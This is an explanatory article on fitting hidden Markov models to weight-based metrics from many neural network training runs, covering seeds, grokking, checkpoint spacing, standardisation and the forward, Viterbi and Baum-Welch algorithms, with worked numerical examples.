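# Hidden Markov models of neural network training metrics

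## Training runs, checkpoints and hidden Markov models

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training run starts with random weights and makes thousands or millions of small updates, each of which adjusts the weights to make the network's answers on a few examples slightly less wrong. Researchers mostly follow a run by plotting how wrong the answers still are. They can also follow the weights by saving a copy of the network at intervals, reducing each copy to a few summary numbers, such as the overall size of the weights, and treating the results as a time series. A hidden Markov model (HMM), a statistical tool long used in speech recognition, can divide such a series into a small number of stages. A single HMM that covers many runs can also show where they diverge. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues,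 2023) introduced this use of HMMs.

### Runs, losses and seeds

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. Researchers choose how many to save and when. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied fifty language-model training runs. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints: one of the untrained network, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps. The first eleven checkpoints therefore come from the first 0.5% of the run.

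The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and each update is meant to lower it. Training loss comes from the examples that drive the updates. Validation loss comes from examples that researchers hold back, so a low validation loss means that the network has learned something that applies to new cases. The two usually fall together until the validation loss starts to climb because the network is fitting quirks of its training examples. Loss curves are hard to interpret because harmful and useful events can both raise the loss. The blog post *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model whose loss rises both when a batch of gibberish turns up in the data and when the model develops in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

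A random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Van der Wal and colleagues changed only the seed across their ten runs of each model size. Their software shuffles whole documents before cutting the text into fixed-length sequences, so each run had different sequences as well as a different order.

Changing the seed can alter the speed of learning because every update builds on the last. Two runs with different seeds start with different weights, the next batch of examples changes those weights in different ways, and each later update depends on the weights that result. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, the luckiest run of the largest model needed one million steps to reach the image quality that the unluckiest reached at two million. For the smaller models the gap was a factor of 1.25. If a training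 recipe appears 1.3 times faster in a single run, a change of seed could have produced the gain. Hu and colleagues studied the problem in 2023 because they thought researchers had good intuitions about settings like the learning rate (the size of each update) but not about the seed.

### Grokking and phase changes

Grokking is generalisation that arrives suddenly, long after a network has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues described it under that name in 2022. The standard demonstration is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder of their sum after division by 113, so that 100 and 50 make 37. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports five runs of a similar task with a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network type behind language models. By about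 step 200 the network had its training examples almost perfectly right, but its accuracy on unseen examples was still at chance. That accuracy reached 99% at step 14,260 on average, after about seventy times as many steps. A common explanation, which Hu, Jain and colleagues repeat, is that one subnetwork memorises, another computes the right function, and the second slowly wins out. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) describe the competition as one between regions of weight space, each with near-zero training loss. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every update, seems to favour generalisation. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), networks trained on the same tasks without it never generalised. That is a reason to expect some trace of grokking in the size of the weights.

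A phase change is a sharp, lasting change in a network's performance or internal structure during training, and grokking is the best-known case. Definitions vary. In *Latent State Transitions in Training Dynamics*, a 2023 workshop paper, Hu, Chen and colleagues used the term for a sharp change in a performance metric. Their journal paper defines a phase transition more exactly, as a period of training that contains an inflection in the loss, a point where the curve starts bending the other way, provided that performance does not then fall back to chance. A grokking run has two by this standard, one when the network memorises and one when it generalises. The test is rather permissive, because any loss curve that stays level, drops and levels off has an inflection, however gently it drops. Language models supply another example of a phase change in the formation of induction heads, components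 that copy from earlier text, which greatly improves the model's ability to copy from context. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) takes the physics more literally and treats the training step as a control parameter, the role that temperature plays when water freezes.

### The hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model assumes that an unobserved process produced a sequence of observations. At each time step, the system is in one of K latent states and generates one observation. The state can change at random from one step to the next. Leonard Baum and Ted Petrie worked out the statistics of such models in 1966. For a training run, each time step t is a checkpoint, the observation zₜ is the list of metric values at that checkpoint, and the latent state sₜ is a label from 1 to K.

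A hidden Markov model has three sets of parameters. The initial probabilities πₖ give the chance that a sequence starts in state k. Each entry aⱼₖ of the transition matrix gives the chance that a system in state j moves to state k at the next step, so each row adds up to one and the diagonal entries are the chances of staying in the same state. The emission distributions describe the observations each state produces. For training metrics, they are Gaussians with one dimension per metric, and each state k has its own mean μₖ (the typical metric values in that state) and covariance Σₖ (how far the values spread around the mean, and which of them rise and fall together). Where observations are symbols instead of measurements, as in the HMM baseline in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (2025), a table of probabilities replaces the Gaussians.

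The model also makes two assumptions. One is that the next state depends only on the current state, and not on how the system got there or how long it has been there. The other is that each observation depends only on the state at that moment. Together they let the probability of a whole sequence of states and observations break up into a product of simple factors:

p(s, z) = π(s₁) · N(z₁; s₁) · a(s₁, s₂) · N(z₂; s₂) · a(s₂, s₃) · N(z₃; s₃) · …

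where N(zₜ; sₜ) is the height of state sₜ's bell curve at the observed value.

Training runs don't quite fit two assumptions of a hidden Markov model. The first is that the chance of leaving a state is the same at every checkpoint. If a state has a 0.8 chance of persisting from one checkpoint to the next, for example, the expected stay is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 checkpoints. The second is that successive observations within a state are independent draws around a fixed mean, whereas the norm of a network's weights usually drifts from each checkpoint to the next. The model may therefore represent a long, smooth drift as a series of states with different means.

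### A worked example

For example, one run might have four checkpoints and one metric, the norm of the weights. After standardisation (rescaling to mean zero and standard deviation one), the four values are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, so the norm falls from each checkpoint to the next.

This example has two states. State A is a high-norm state whose observations follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. State B is a low-norm state whose observations follow a Gaussian with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. Runs start in A with probability 0.9 and in B with probability 0.1. A run in A stays there with probability 0.8 and moves to B with probability 0.2. A run in B stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to A with probability 0.1. In practice, a fitting procedure estimates these numbers from the data, but here they are given.

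| Checkpoint | Metric | Density under A | Density under B | Filtered probability of A | Filtered probability of B | Best path ending in A | Best path ending in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.3683 | 0.0224 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.331 | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2897 | 0.1942 | 0.853 | 0.147 | 0.0768 | 0.0129 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.1942 | 0.2897 | 0.607 | 0.393 | 0.0119 | 0.0045 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 0.0224 | 0.3683 | 0.063 | 0.937 | 0.0002 | 0.0015 |

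The filtered probability of a state is its probability given the observations up to and including the current checkpoint. The forward algorithm computes it one checkpoint at a time. At checkpoint 1, it multiplies each state's initial probability by the density of the observed value under that state, which gives 0.9 × 0.3683 = 0.3315 for A and 0.1 × 0.0224 = 0.0022 for B. It then divides both by their sum, so A has probability 0.993.

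At checkpoint 2, the first step is to predict the state. The run can be in A either because it stayed there or because it returned from B, so the predicted probability of A is 0.993 × 0.8 + 0.007 × 0.1 = 0.795, which leaves 0.205 for B. The second step multiplies each prediction by the likelihood of the new observation in that state, giving 0.795 × 0.2897 = 0.2303 for A and 0.205 × 0.1942 = 0.0398 for B. Dividing by their sum gives A a probability of 0.853. The same two steps apply at checkpoints 3 and 4. At checkpoint 3, the value −0.2 fits B slightly better than A, but the prediction is 0.697 for A and 0.303 for B, so A remains more probable, at 0.607. B becomes more probable only at checkpoint 4, where the value is clearly low.

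The Viterbi algorithm finds the single path through the states that is most probable as a whole. It goes through the checkpoints in the same way as the forward algorithm, but instead of adding up the ways of arriving in a state, it keeps the most probable one and records the previous state. For state B at checkpoint 3, the path could have moved from A, which gives 0.0768 × 0.2 = 0.0154, or stayed in B, which gives 0.0129 × 0.9 = 0.0116. The move from A is more probable, and multiplying by the density 0.2897 gives 0.0045. At checkpoint 4 the best way into B is from B (0.0045 × 0.9 = 0.0040, against 0.0119 × 0.2 = 0.0024 from A), and the final score for ending in B is 0.0015, well above the 0.0002 for ending in A. Tracing the recorded states backwards gives the path A, A, B, B.

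At checkpoint 3 the two methods disagree. The forward algorithm favours A because it uses only the first three values. The Viterbi path assigns B because it also uses the fourth, and a run that is certain to be low at checkpoint 4 was probably already low at checkpoint 3. Using all four values raises the probability of B at checkpoint 3 from 0.39 to 0.70. Filtered probabilities suit a run that is still in progress, while a Viterbi path suits a finished run that needs one label per checkpoint. However, a single path can look more certain than it is. Here A, A, B, B has only 39% of the total probability, while A, B, B, B has 30% and A, A, A, B has 23%. Under the model, it is much more certain that the norm state changed than when it changed.

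With two states and four checkpoints there are sixteen possible state paths, few enough to score every one. With five states and 154 checkpoints there are more than 10¹⁰⁷, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path with 25 comparisons per checkpoint, fewer than 4,000 in all.

### One model for many runs

In 2023, Hu and colleagues proposed training the same network many times with different seeds, computing the same metrics at every checkpoint, and fitting one HMM to all the resulting sequences. Because the runs share a model, a state label means the same thing in each run, so a researcher can check which runs passed through state 2 and whether those runs were slow. The fit does not use the loss, so any match between the latent states and jumps in a loss curve is not built into the procedure.

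Fitting an HMM with full-covariance Gaussians directly to a network's weights would require far too many parameters. A Gaussian over d quantities has d means and d(d + 1)/2 distinct variances and covariances. That is 119 numbers per state for the 14 metrics that Hu and colleagues chose, but about 98 trillion for the smallest PolyPythias network, which has 14 million weights. The ten runs of that network supply only 1,540 checkpoints from which to estimate them. The count grows with the square of the number of weights, and so does the amount of data that a reliable fit would need. Keeping only a variance for each weight, without covariances, would still leave 28 million numbers per state. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) instead compresses the weights into a few principal components, the directions along which the networks differ most, and then fits Gaussians without covariances.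 Hand-picked metrics are another way to compress the weights, with the advantage that each has a meaning a reader can check.

Hu and colleagues wanted discrete states because earlier work, by Neel Nanda and colleagues on modular addition and Catherine Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, had shown that learning can pass through a few qualitatively distinct stages. Among models with discrete states, they chose the HMM for its simplicity. K-means clustering, which groups checkpoints by similarity, is simpler but ignores their order. An HMM with five states will divide a run among at most five labels whether or not the run has stages, so the labels alone cannot be evidence that training is discrete.

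The workshop paper appeared in 2023 at a meeting on high-dimensional learning dynamics and reported results on two grokking tasks and on language modelling. Hu and colleagues wrote on their poster for *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* that they aimed to understand random variation between runs and to analyse phase transitions. The full paper followed in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the same year and covered five tasks, including image classification.

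Later papers applied the method to other questions. Van der Wal and colleagues used it in 2025 to compare their fifty language-model runs and identify the abnormal ones. The same year, Hu, Jain and colleagues applied it to a single modular addition run as a teaching example. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, fitted one HMM across several orderings of the same training text to test whether the order changes which stages a language model goes through or only how long it spends in each. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* (2026) uses HMMs to compare how well 53 candidate metrics pick up the phases of training. Guan's work is furthest from the original setting. Its observations are separate finished classifiers, trained on successive slices of a dated collection of posts or reviews, and its latent states mark periods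 in the data.

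## Choosing the runs, the checkpoints and the metrics

Before fitting an HMM, a researcher decides how many runs to train, which checkpoints to save, which metrics to compute and how to put them on a common scale. Each decision limits what the HMM can find. For example, the HMM assigns the same states to two runs whose metrics match, however different the networks are.

### Number of runs

For each task except language modelling, Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks with different seeds. They fitted the HMM to 32 of them and used the other eight to choose the number of states. For language modelling they used five runs from MultiBERTs, a public collection of replications of the language model BERT that other researchers trained. Van der Wal and colleagues had ten runs per model size, and Elgaar and Amiri had three per ordering of their training text.

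The number of runs matters most for rare behaviour. If one run in ten follows an unusual path, the probability that no run in the sample follows it is 73% with three runs, 59% with five, 35% with ten and 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰) with forty. Hu and colleagues advise using many seeds for this reason. In their grokking experiments, the unusual runs were the few that converged early, and those were the most informative.

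More runs also provide more data for estimating the HMM. Each of the five MultiBERTs runs has 28 saved checkpoints, which makes 140 checkpoints and 1,960 metric values. The Gaussians of a five-state HMM have 595 parameters to estimate from these values, 119 per state. Computing budgets are limited, so Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at networks of 410 million weights to allow more seeds and more checkpoints per run.

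### Spacing of checkpoints

An HMM uses the same transition matrix between every pair of consecutive checkpoints, however many training steps separate them. This is harmless when checkpoints are evenly spaced, but the PolyPythias checkpoints are much closer together at the start of a run. An expected stay of five checkpoints in a state therefore means about 5,000 steps late in training but at most 16 steps at the beginning. Since 142 of the 153 gaps are 1,000 steps long, the fitted probabilities mostly describe transitions over that interval.

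A standard HMM does not adjust for uneven gaps between checkpoints, but the transition probabilities can be corrected when the gaps are known. In the two-state example above, a run in state A stayed there with probability 0.8, and a run in state B moved to A with probability 0.1. Over a gap twice as long, a run that starts in A ends in A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. In general, the transition matrix for a gap m times as long is the original matrix raised to the power m.

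The eleven closely spaced checkpoints probably do little harm in PolyPythias. In every model size, the average first change of state came at step 2,000 or later, so these checkpoints normally all fall in the first state. They make up 7% of a run's checkpoints but almost none of its steps, so they inflate the first state's share of the run. The inflation is the same in every ordinary run.

Saving checkpoints more often takes more storage and makes neighbouring checkpoints nearly identical. The HMM still treats each one as an independent observation, so ten times as many checkpoints make the state labels look far more certain, although the extra checkpoints add little information about the run.

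### The fourteen metrics

Hu and colleagues computed 14 metrics at each checkpoint. Nine describe the spread of the weights and biases. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to each of its outputs. The other five describe what a layer does to the signal that passes through it, and they are based largely on singular values. The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks input vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest one, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply the length of any vector.

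In the formulas below, the network has K weight matrices W₁ to W_K and N weights in total. For matrix k, Aₖ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, Fₖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and mₖ is its spectral norm.

| Metric | Group | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Spread | (1/K) Σ Aₖ | Total size of the weights in a typical matrix |
| L2 | Spread | (1/K) Σ Fₖ | Distance of the weights from zero |
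| L1/L2 | Spread | (1/K) Σ Aₖ/Fₖ | Sparsity; lower values mean that fewer weights carry most of the size |
| μ(w) | Spread | (1/N) Σ wᵢ | Average weight |
| median(w) | Spread | Middle value of all weights | Typical weight, little affected by extremes |
| σ(w) | Spread | (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − μ(w))² | Variance of the weights |
| μ(b) | Spread | Average of the biases | Average bias |
| median(b) | Spread | Middle value of all biases | Typical bias |
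| σ(b) | Spread | Variance of the biases, as for weights | Spread of the biases |
| trace | Function | (1/K) Σ tr(Wₖ) | Sum of a matrix's diagonal entries; how far outputs point along inputs |
| λmax | Function | (1/K) Σ mₖ | Greatest stretch of a typical layer |
| trace/λmax | Function | (1/K) Σ tr(Wₖ)/mₖ | The trace relative to the greatest stretch |
| μ(λ) | Function | Average of all singular values | Typical stretch |
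| σ(λ) | Function | Variance of all singular values | How unevenly layers stretch different directions |

The L1/L2 ratio of a matrix ranges from 1, when only one entry is nonzero, to the square root of the number of entries, when all entries have the same absolute value. For a 128-by-128 matrix, the maximum is 128.

The L2 formula in the table corrects the one that Hu and colleagues printed, (1/K) Σ √(wᵢ²), which has the square root inside the sum. Since √(wᵢ²) is the absolute value of wᵢ, the printed formula gives L1 again. The *Metrics* documentation page of visualizing-training, the software package based on the paper, repeats the error. Hu and colleagues very probably did not compute L2 this way. If they had, the ratio L1/L2 would be 1 at every checkpoint, but in one of their image-classification experiments it falls by 2.12 standard deviations between two states. They also describe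 L2 as the distance of the weights from the origin, which requires the root outside the sum. Anyone who programs the metrics from the printed formula will get identical values for L1 and L2 and a constant L1/L2, and standardising a constant means dividing by zero.

Even with the square root in the right place, "averaged over matrices" could mean two things. For two matrices with norms 3 and 4, it could mean the average of the norms, which is 3.5, or the norm of all the weights together divided by the number of matrices, which is 5/2 = 2.5. Hu and colleagues average so that they can compare networks of different depths. Only the first calculation allows this, because the second gives smaller values as a network gains layers of the same size.

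The 14 metrics do not include loss or accuracy, and a researcher can compute them all from the saved weights, without any data or running the network. Hu and colleagues also left out layer normalisation, which rescales the signal between layers, and the embedding matrices, which turn each input symbol into a list of numbers, because they cared mainly about changes in the function that the network computes. That is a rather weak reason for excluding the embeddings, which are part of the function and also change during training. Averaging over matrices also hides where a change happens. If the norm of one layer rises by as much as that of another falls, L2 does not change.

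The HMM in *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* also took norms, means and variances of the weights as input, and no losses. Losses on individual validation examples were used in a separate principal component analysis. The visualizing-training package has the same 14 metrics and two more that apply only to modular addition. One, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly the network's outputs respond to small changes in each of the two input numbers. The other measures how much the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. Unlike the 14, both require running the network on examples. The package's *Step By Step Guide* gives the total as 20, but the package itself lists 16.

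Users can also choose a subset of the metrics by passing the column names to visualizing-training's *HMM Module*. In Hu and colleagues' worked example, published with the package, the HMM uses three metrics (the variance of the weights, L1 and L2) from four short modular addition runs, and each state has variances but no covariances. The metrics come from the attention block, which combines information from different positions in the input, and from the feed-forward block after it.

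### Reordering hidden units

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different weights. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. Two runs with different seeds that learn the same thing will usually have their hidden units in different orders. A metric that depends on this order will therefore differ between runs for reasons unrelated to what the networks compute.

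Swapping two hidden units swaps two rows in the matrix that leads into the layer, two columns in the matrix that leads out of it, and two biases. Sums, means, medians and variances do not depend on the order of their entries, so all nine spread metrics stay the same. Singular values also stay the same, because they depend on the lengths of vectors, and reordering a vector's entries does not change its length. The trace can change, because it adds up only the entries on the diagonal, and a swap changes which entries those are.

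A matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) has trace 3 + 2 = 5. Swapping the two units changes the rows to (0, 2) and (3, 1), and the trace becomes 0 + 1 = 1. The swap doesn't change the sum of the absolute values (6), the square root of the summed squares (3.74) or the spectral norm (3.26). If training raises the 3 to 4 and lowers the 1 to 0, the trace rises from 5 to 6 in the first network and falls from 1 to 0 in the second, although the two networks compute the same function as each other both before and after training. Standardising each run over time removes the difference in level between the two traces, but one still rises while the other falls.

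Reordering a network's units leaves 12 of the 14 metrics unchanged, but the trace and the ratio trace/λmax can differ between equivalent networks. The trace stays the same if the rows and columns are reordered in the same way, as happens in a recurrent network when a matrix connects a layer to itself. Most matrices connect two different layers, and many aren't square. The first layer of the sparse-parity network, for example, connects 40 inputs to 128 hidden units. The trace has no standard definition for a non-square matrix, and the glossary of Hu and colleagues gives no rule. A researcher who wants to compare seeds could drop both trace metrics and lose little. Reordering is a much larger problem for an HMM that takes principal components of the raw weights as its input, which needs a step that first matches up the units of different networks.

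Rescaling can also change the norm of the weights without changing the function the network computes. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive signals on unchanged and block negative ones. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function the same. For example, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 become 4 and 1.5, so the sum of their absolute values rises from 5 to 5.5. Weight decay limits this effect by pushing the network towards the smaller norm, but does not rule it out.

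### The cost of singular values

Most of the metrics need one pass over the weights. Computing the exact singular values of an n-by-n matrix takes on the order of n³ operations, so a matrix twice as wide takes about eight times as long, and the researcher repeats this for every matrix, checkpoint and run. Hu and colleagues recommend approximations for large networks. Streaming algorithms read a matrix in pieces, so the whole matrix never has to fit in memory. A sketch replaces the matrix with a much smaller one that stretches vectors by nearly the same amounts. Random projections shrink the matrix by multiplying it by a random one.

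A good sketch preserves the largest singular values, so it gives a decent estimate of λmax. It estimates the average poorly, because a sketch with 50 rows has at most 50 nonzero singular values, however many the full matrix has.

To find λmax alone, a researcher can multiply a random vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescale the result and repeat. The vector turns towards the direction of greatest stretch, and its growth per round approaches the squared spectral norm. The variance σ(λ) takes little extra computation once the average is known, because the squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared weights. For the two-by-two matrix above, the squared weights add up to 14 and the average singular value is 2.55, so the variance is 14/2 − 2.55², or about 0.5. Only the average needs the full calculation. The same identity shows how much the metrics overlap. Hu and colleagues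 knew that their metrics were related, but they still recommend a varied set so that the HMM can pick up interactions between them.

### Standardisation

The metrics differ enormously in size. The average weight of the MultiBERTs networks ends up near 0.000037, while the L1 norm of a large matrix can run into the thousands. In theory this doesn't affect a Gaussian HMM with full covariances, because changing a metric's units for all runs rescales every state's density by the same factor. In practice, fitting usually starts from a rough grouping of the checkpoints, which the largest metrics would dominate. Standardising the metrics avoids this, but the choice of values used to compute the mean and standard deviation matters a great deal.

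Hu and colleagues standardised each metric within each run, using its mean and standard deviation over time. A second option is to standardise across seeds at each checkpoint, which shows how a run compares with the others at that point. A third is to pool all runs and checkpoints. The table shows all three applied to a weight norm in three invented runs with four checkpoints each.

| Run | Raw norm | Per run, over time | Across seeds, per checkpoint | Pooled |
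|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | −1.22, −1.22, −1.22, −1.22 | 0.36, −0.36, −1.08, −1.81 |
| 2 | 12, 10, 8, 6 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.08, 0.36, −0.36, −1.08 |
| 3 | 14, 12, 10, 8 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.22, 1.22, 1.22, 1.22 | 1.81, 1.08, 0.36, −0.36 |

Standardising per run makes the three runs identical, because using each run's own mean and scale removes differences in level and in how far the norm fell. An HMM fitted to the third column would give all the runs the same path. Standardising across seeds keeps the differences in level but removes the decline that all three runs share, so an HMM fitted to the fourth column would probably give each run a single state of its own. Pooling keeps both the level and the trend.

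The usual argument for standardising each series separately, given in the documentation of GLHMM, a toolbox for fitting HMMs to recordings from many subjects, is that it keeps spurious differences between subjects from driving the states. Differences between neural network training runs are less obviously spurious. Hu and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Ziming Liu and colleagues that grokking is slow because the weights take a long time to reach a particular norm. If that is right, the absolute norm matters, and per-run standardisation discards it. A fall of one standard deviation can also be a large absolute change in one run and a small one in another.

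It is harder to tell how van der Wal and colleagues standardised their metrics. They write that they did so across seeds "for each checkpoint within each model size". Taken literally, this is the fourth column of the table, but it could also be a loose description of pooling all the checkpoints of one size. Their appendix lists the 14 metrics but doesn't explain the standardisation, and the results are ambiguous. In the smaller sizes nearly all runs pass through the same states at about the same steps, which is easy to explain if the shared trend was still in the data. Under the literal reading, the ten runs average exactly zero at every checkpoint, so states that all ten share could differ only in how the metrics vary together.

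The largest size, with two abnormal runs out of ten, fits the literal reading better. If two runs move away together while the other eight stay together, standardising across seeds puts the two at +2 and the eight at −0.5, however far the two have moved. At one change of state among the normal runs, the reported falls in the leading metrics are 0.42, 0.44 and 0.50, about the size this would produce. Whichever procedure the paper used, standardising across seeds suits a search for abnormal runs, which was one of the paper's aims.

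Per-run standardisation also affects attempts to forecast a run's outcome early. The mean and standard deviation come from the whole run, so later checkpoints change the standardised values of earlier ones. Run 1 in the table has a norm of 8 at its second checkpoint. If the run has only reached that checkpoint, the standardised value is −1.00. After four checkpoints it is 0.45. If the norm then stays at 4 for another four checkpoints, the standardised value at checkpoint 2 becomes 1.15. The HMM could well put checkpoint 2 in a different state each time, although the network there is the same.

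Hu and colleagues limited the effect by computing the mean and standard deviation from at most the first 1,000 checkpoints, so checkpoints after that don't change earlier values. A function in the visualizing-training package, documented in its *Utils Module*, goes further and by default keeps only the first 1,000 rows of each run. Within the first 1,000 checkpoints, later values still affect earlier ones. This does not undermine Hu and colleagues' results, because they were explaining convergence times after the fact, not forecasting them. But a test that feeds the HMM the first 100 checkpoints of a finished run, standardised over the whole run, gives it information about the future.

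A fair forecast can use only data available at the time. One option is to standardise each metric in the new run with its mean and standard deviation from earlier, finished runs, which also preserves differences in level. Another is to compare the new run with finished runs at the same checkpoint, but this removes the shared trend. Recomputing the run's own mean at every new checkpoint also avoids looking ahead, but the HMM then has to learn from runs standardised in the same way, and the first few values will vary a lot because they depend on so few checkpoints.

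## Fitting the model and choosing the number of states

The two-state example used given parameters. In practice, researchers estimate them from the standardised metrics with the Baum-Welch algorithm, which Gundersen (2020), in *Inference for Hidden Markov Models*, describes as expectation-maximisation for HMMs. Expectation-maximisation is a general method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing, in this case the state labels. Baum-Welch starts from a guess at the parameters and uses the forward algorithm and a matching backward one to calculate the probability of each label. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the parameters by weighted averaging and counting, and repeats the two steps.

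### Baum-Welch step by step

The forward pass computes αₜ(k), the probability density of the first t observations together with the run being in state k at checkpoint t. These are the filtered probabilities of the earlier example before rescaling. The backward pass computes βₜ(k), the density of all later observations given state k at checkpoint t. It sets β to 1 at the last checkpoint and works towards the first:

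βₜ(j) = Σₖ a(j, k) · N(zₜ₊₁; k) · βₜ₊₁(k)

The product of the two, divided by the density p(z) of the whole sequence, is the smoothed probability of a state, which uses every observation in the run. A similar product gives the probability that the run moved from state j to state k between two checkpoints:

γₜ(k) = αₜ(k) · βₜ(k) / p(z)

ξₜ(j, k) = αₜ(j) · a(j, k) · N(zₜ₊₁; k) · βₜ₊₁(k) / p(z)

In the two-state example, the forward pass gives 0.0122 for A and 0.0079 for B at checkpoint 3. The backward values are 0.8 × 0.0224 + 0.2 × 0.3683 = 0.0916 for A and 0.1 × 0.0224 + 0.9 × 0.3683 = 0.3337 for B. Multiplying and rescaling gives B a probability of 0.70. The same calculation at every checkpoint gives these weights:

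| Checkpoint | Metric | Smoothed probability of A | Smoothed probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.687 | 0.313 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.297 | 0.703 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 0.063 | 0.937 |

The second half of the step re-estimates the parameters with these weights. The new mean of A is the weighted average of the four values, 1.376/2.037 = 0.68, and the new mean of B is −0.70. The standard deviations fall from 1 to 0.76 for A and 0.69 for B. The expected number of moves from A to B is 0.94, and the run spends an expected 1.97 of its first three checkpoints in A, so the probability of moving from A to B rises from 0.2 to 0.94/1.97 = 0.48. The density of the four observations rises from 0.0038 to 0.0131. The algorithm then repeats both halves with the new parameters until the density stops rising.

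With several runs, the two passes go through each run separately, and the updates add up the weights over all the runs. If n numbers the runs, the updates are:

μₖ = Σₙ Σₜ γₜ(k) · zₜ / Σₙ Σₜ γₜ(k)

Σₖ = Σₙ Σₜ γₜ(k) · (zₜ − μₖ)(zₜ − μₖ)ᵀ / Σₙ Σₜ γₜ(k)

a(j, k) = Σₙ Σₜ ξₜ(j, k) / Σₙ Σₜ γₜ(j)

The sums in the last line leave out each run's final checkpoint because no checkpoint follows it. The new initial probabilities are the average of γ₁(k) over the runs. Software usually takes all the runs as one long table with a separate list of their lengths. If a user forgets the list, the algorithm treats the jump from the end of one run to the start of the next as a real transition, so ten runs would add nine false transitions.

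A state can also shrink onto a handful of checkpoints. As its variance approaches zero, the height of its bell curve and the density the model assigns to the data grow without limit. With 14 metrics and full covariances, this can happen to any state with fewer than 15 checkpoints, because so few points have no spread in at least one direction. The MultiBERTs fit was fairly close to this limit, with 112 checkpoints from four of the five runs, or about 22 per state if there are five states. Software usually prevents the collapse by adding a small constant to the variances.

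### Local optima and restarts

No step of Baum-Welch lowers the likelihood, the density of the data under the current parameters. But the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters improves the fit, although a very different set would fit better. Suppose that the runs pass through three plateaus, two close together and one far away, and that two of the model's three states start on the far plateau. Those two will share it, and the third will cover both of the close ones. Moving one of the two states to a close plateau would fit the data better, but that state has almost no weight on the checkpoints there, so the updates never move it there.

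Some optima differ only in how the states are numbered, which is harmless. Five states can be numbered in 120 ways, all with the same likelihood, so a state's number has no meaning. Other differences between optima matter because they put the boundaries between states in different places.

The usual remedy is to fit the model many times from different random starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. *Using AIC and BIC for Model Selection*, a tutorial for the Python HMM library hmmlearn, does this for every number of states, as did Guan. The package by Hu and colleagues saves the best model for each number of states, which suggests several fits, though its worked example caps iterations at 10. Elgaar and Amiri, like van der Wal and colleagues, name Baum-Welch but do not mention restarts. Keeping only the best fit also hides how much the fits disagree. Reporting how many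 checkpoints are assigned to different states by fits with near-best likelihoods would be more informative.

### Counting the parameters

An HMM with K states and d metrics has K − 1 free initial probabilities, because they add up to one, and K(K − 1) free transition probabilities. Together these make K² − 1. Each state's Gaussian adds d + d(d + 1)/2 more with full covariances, or 2d with diagonal ones, which keep only the variances. For the 14 metrics the totals are:

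| States | Full covariances | Diagonal covariances |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 365 | 92 |
| 4 | 491 | 127 |
| 5 | 619 | 164 |
| 6 | 749 | 203 |

Nearly all of the parameters describe the Gaussians. In the five-state model with full covariances, only 24 of the 619 parameters describe how runs start and move between states.

Diagonal covariances take less computation, but they treat the metrics as independent within a state, and many of the 14 metrics overlap. At the first checkpoint of the two-state example, the value 1.4 is about 16 times as dense under A as under B. If the same metric appears twice, a diagonal model multiplies the two ratios and gets about 270, although the second copy adds no information. Full covariances avoid this double counting, but when two metrics nearly always move together, a tiny departure from their usual relation can outweigh a large change in both.

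The worked example in Hu and colleagues' package uses diagonal covariances, but users can change the setting. The paper gives each state a covariance matrix Σₖ, but this notation also covers diagonal matrices, so it doesn't show which type produced the results.

### BIC, AIC and the number of observations

Likelihood alone can't decide the number of states. In the hmmlearn tutorial it goes on rising as states are added, since each extra state gives the model more freedom. Another of the library's tutorials, hmmlearn's *Learning an HMM using VI and EM*, shows that variational inference, which estimates a distribution over the parameters instead of single values, can settle on the correct number by itself. The training studies used the more common approach, a score that charges for parameters. If L is the likelihood, p the number of parameters and n the number of observations, the Akaike information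 criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2p

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does when there are at least 8 observations. Hu and colleagues chose BIC because its larger penalty favors models with fewer states, which are easier to interpret.

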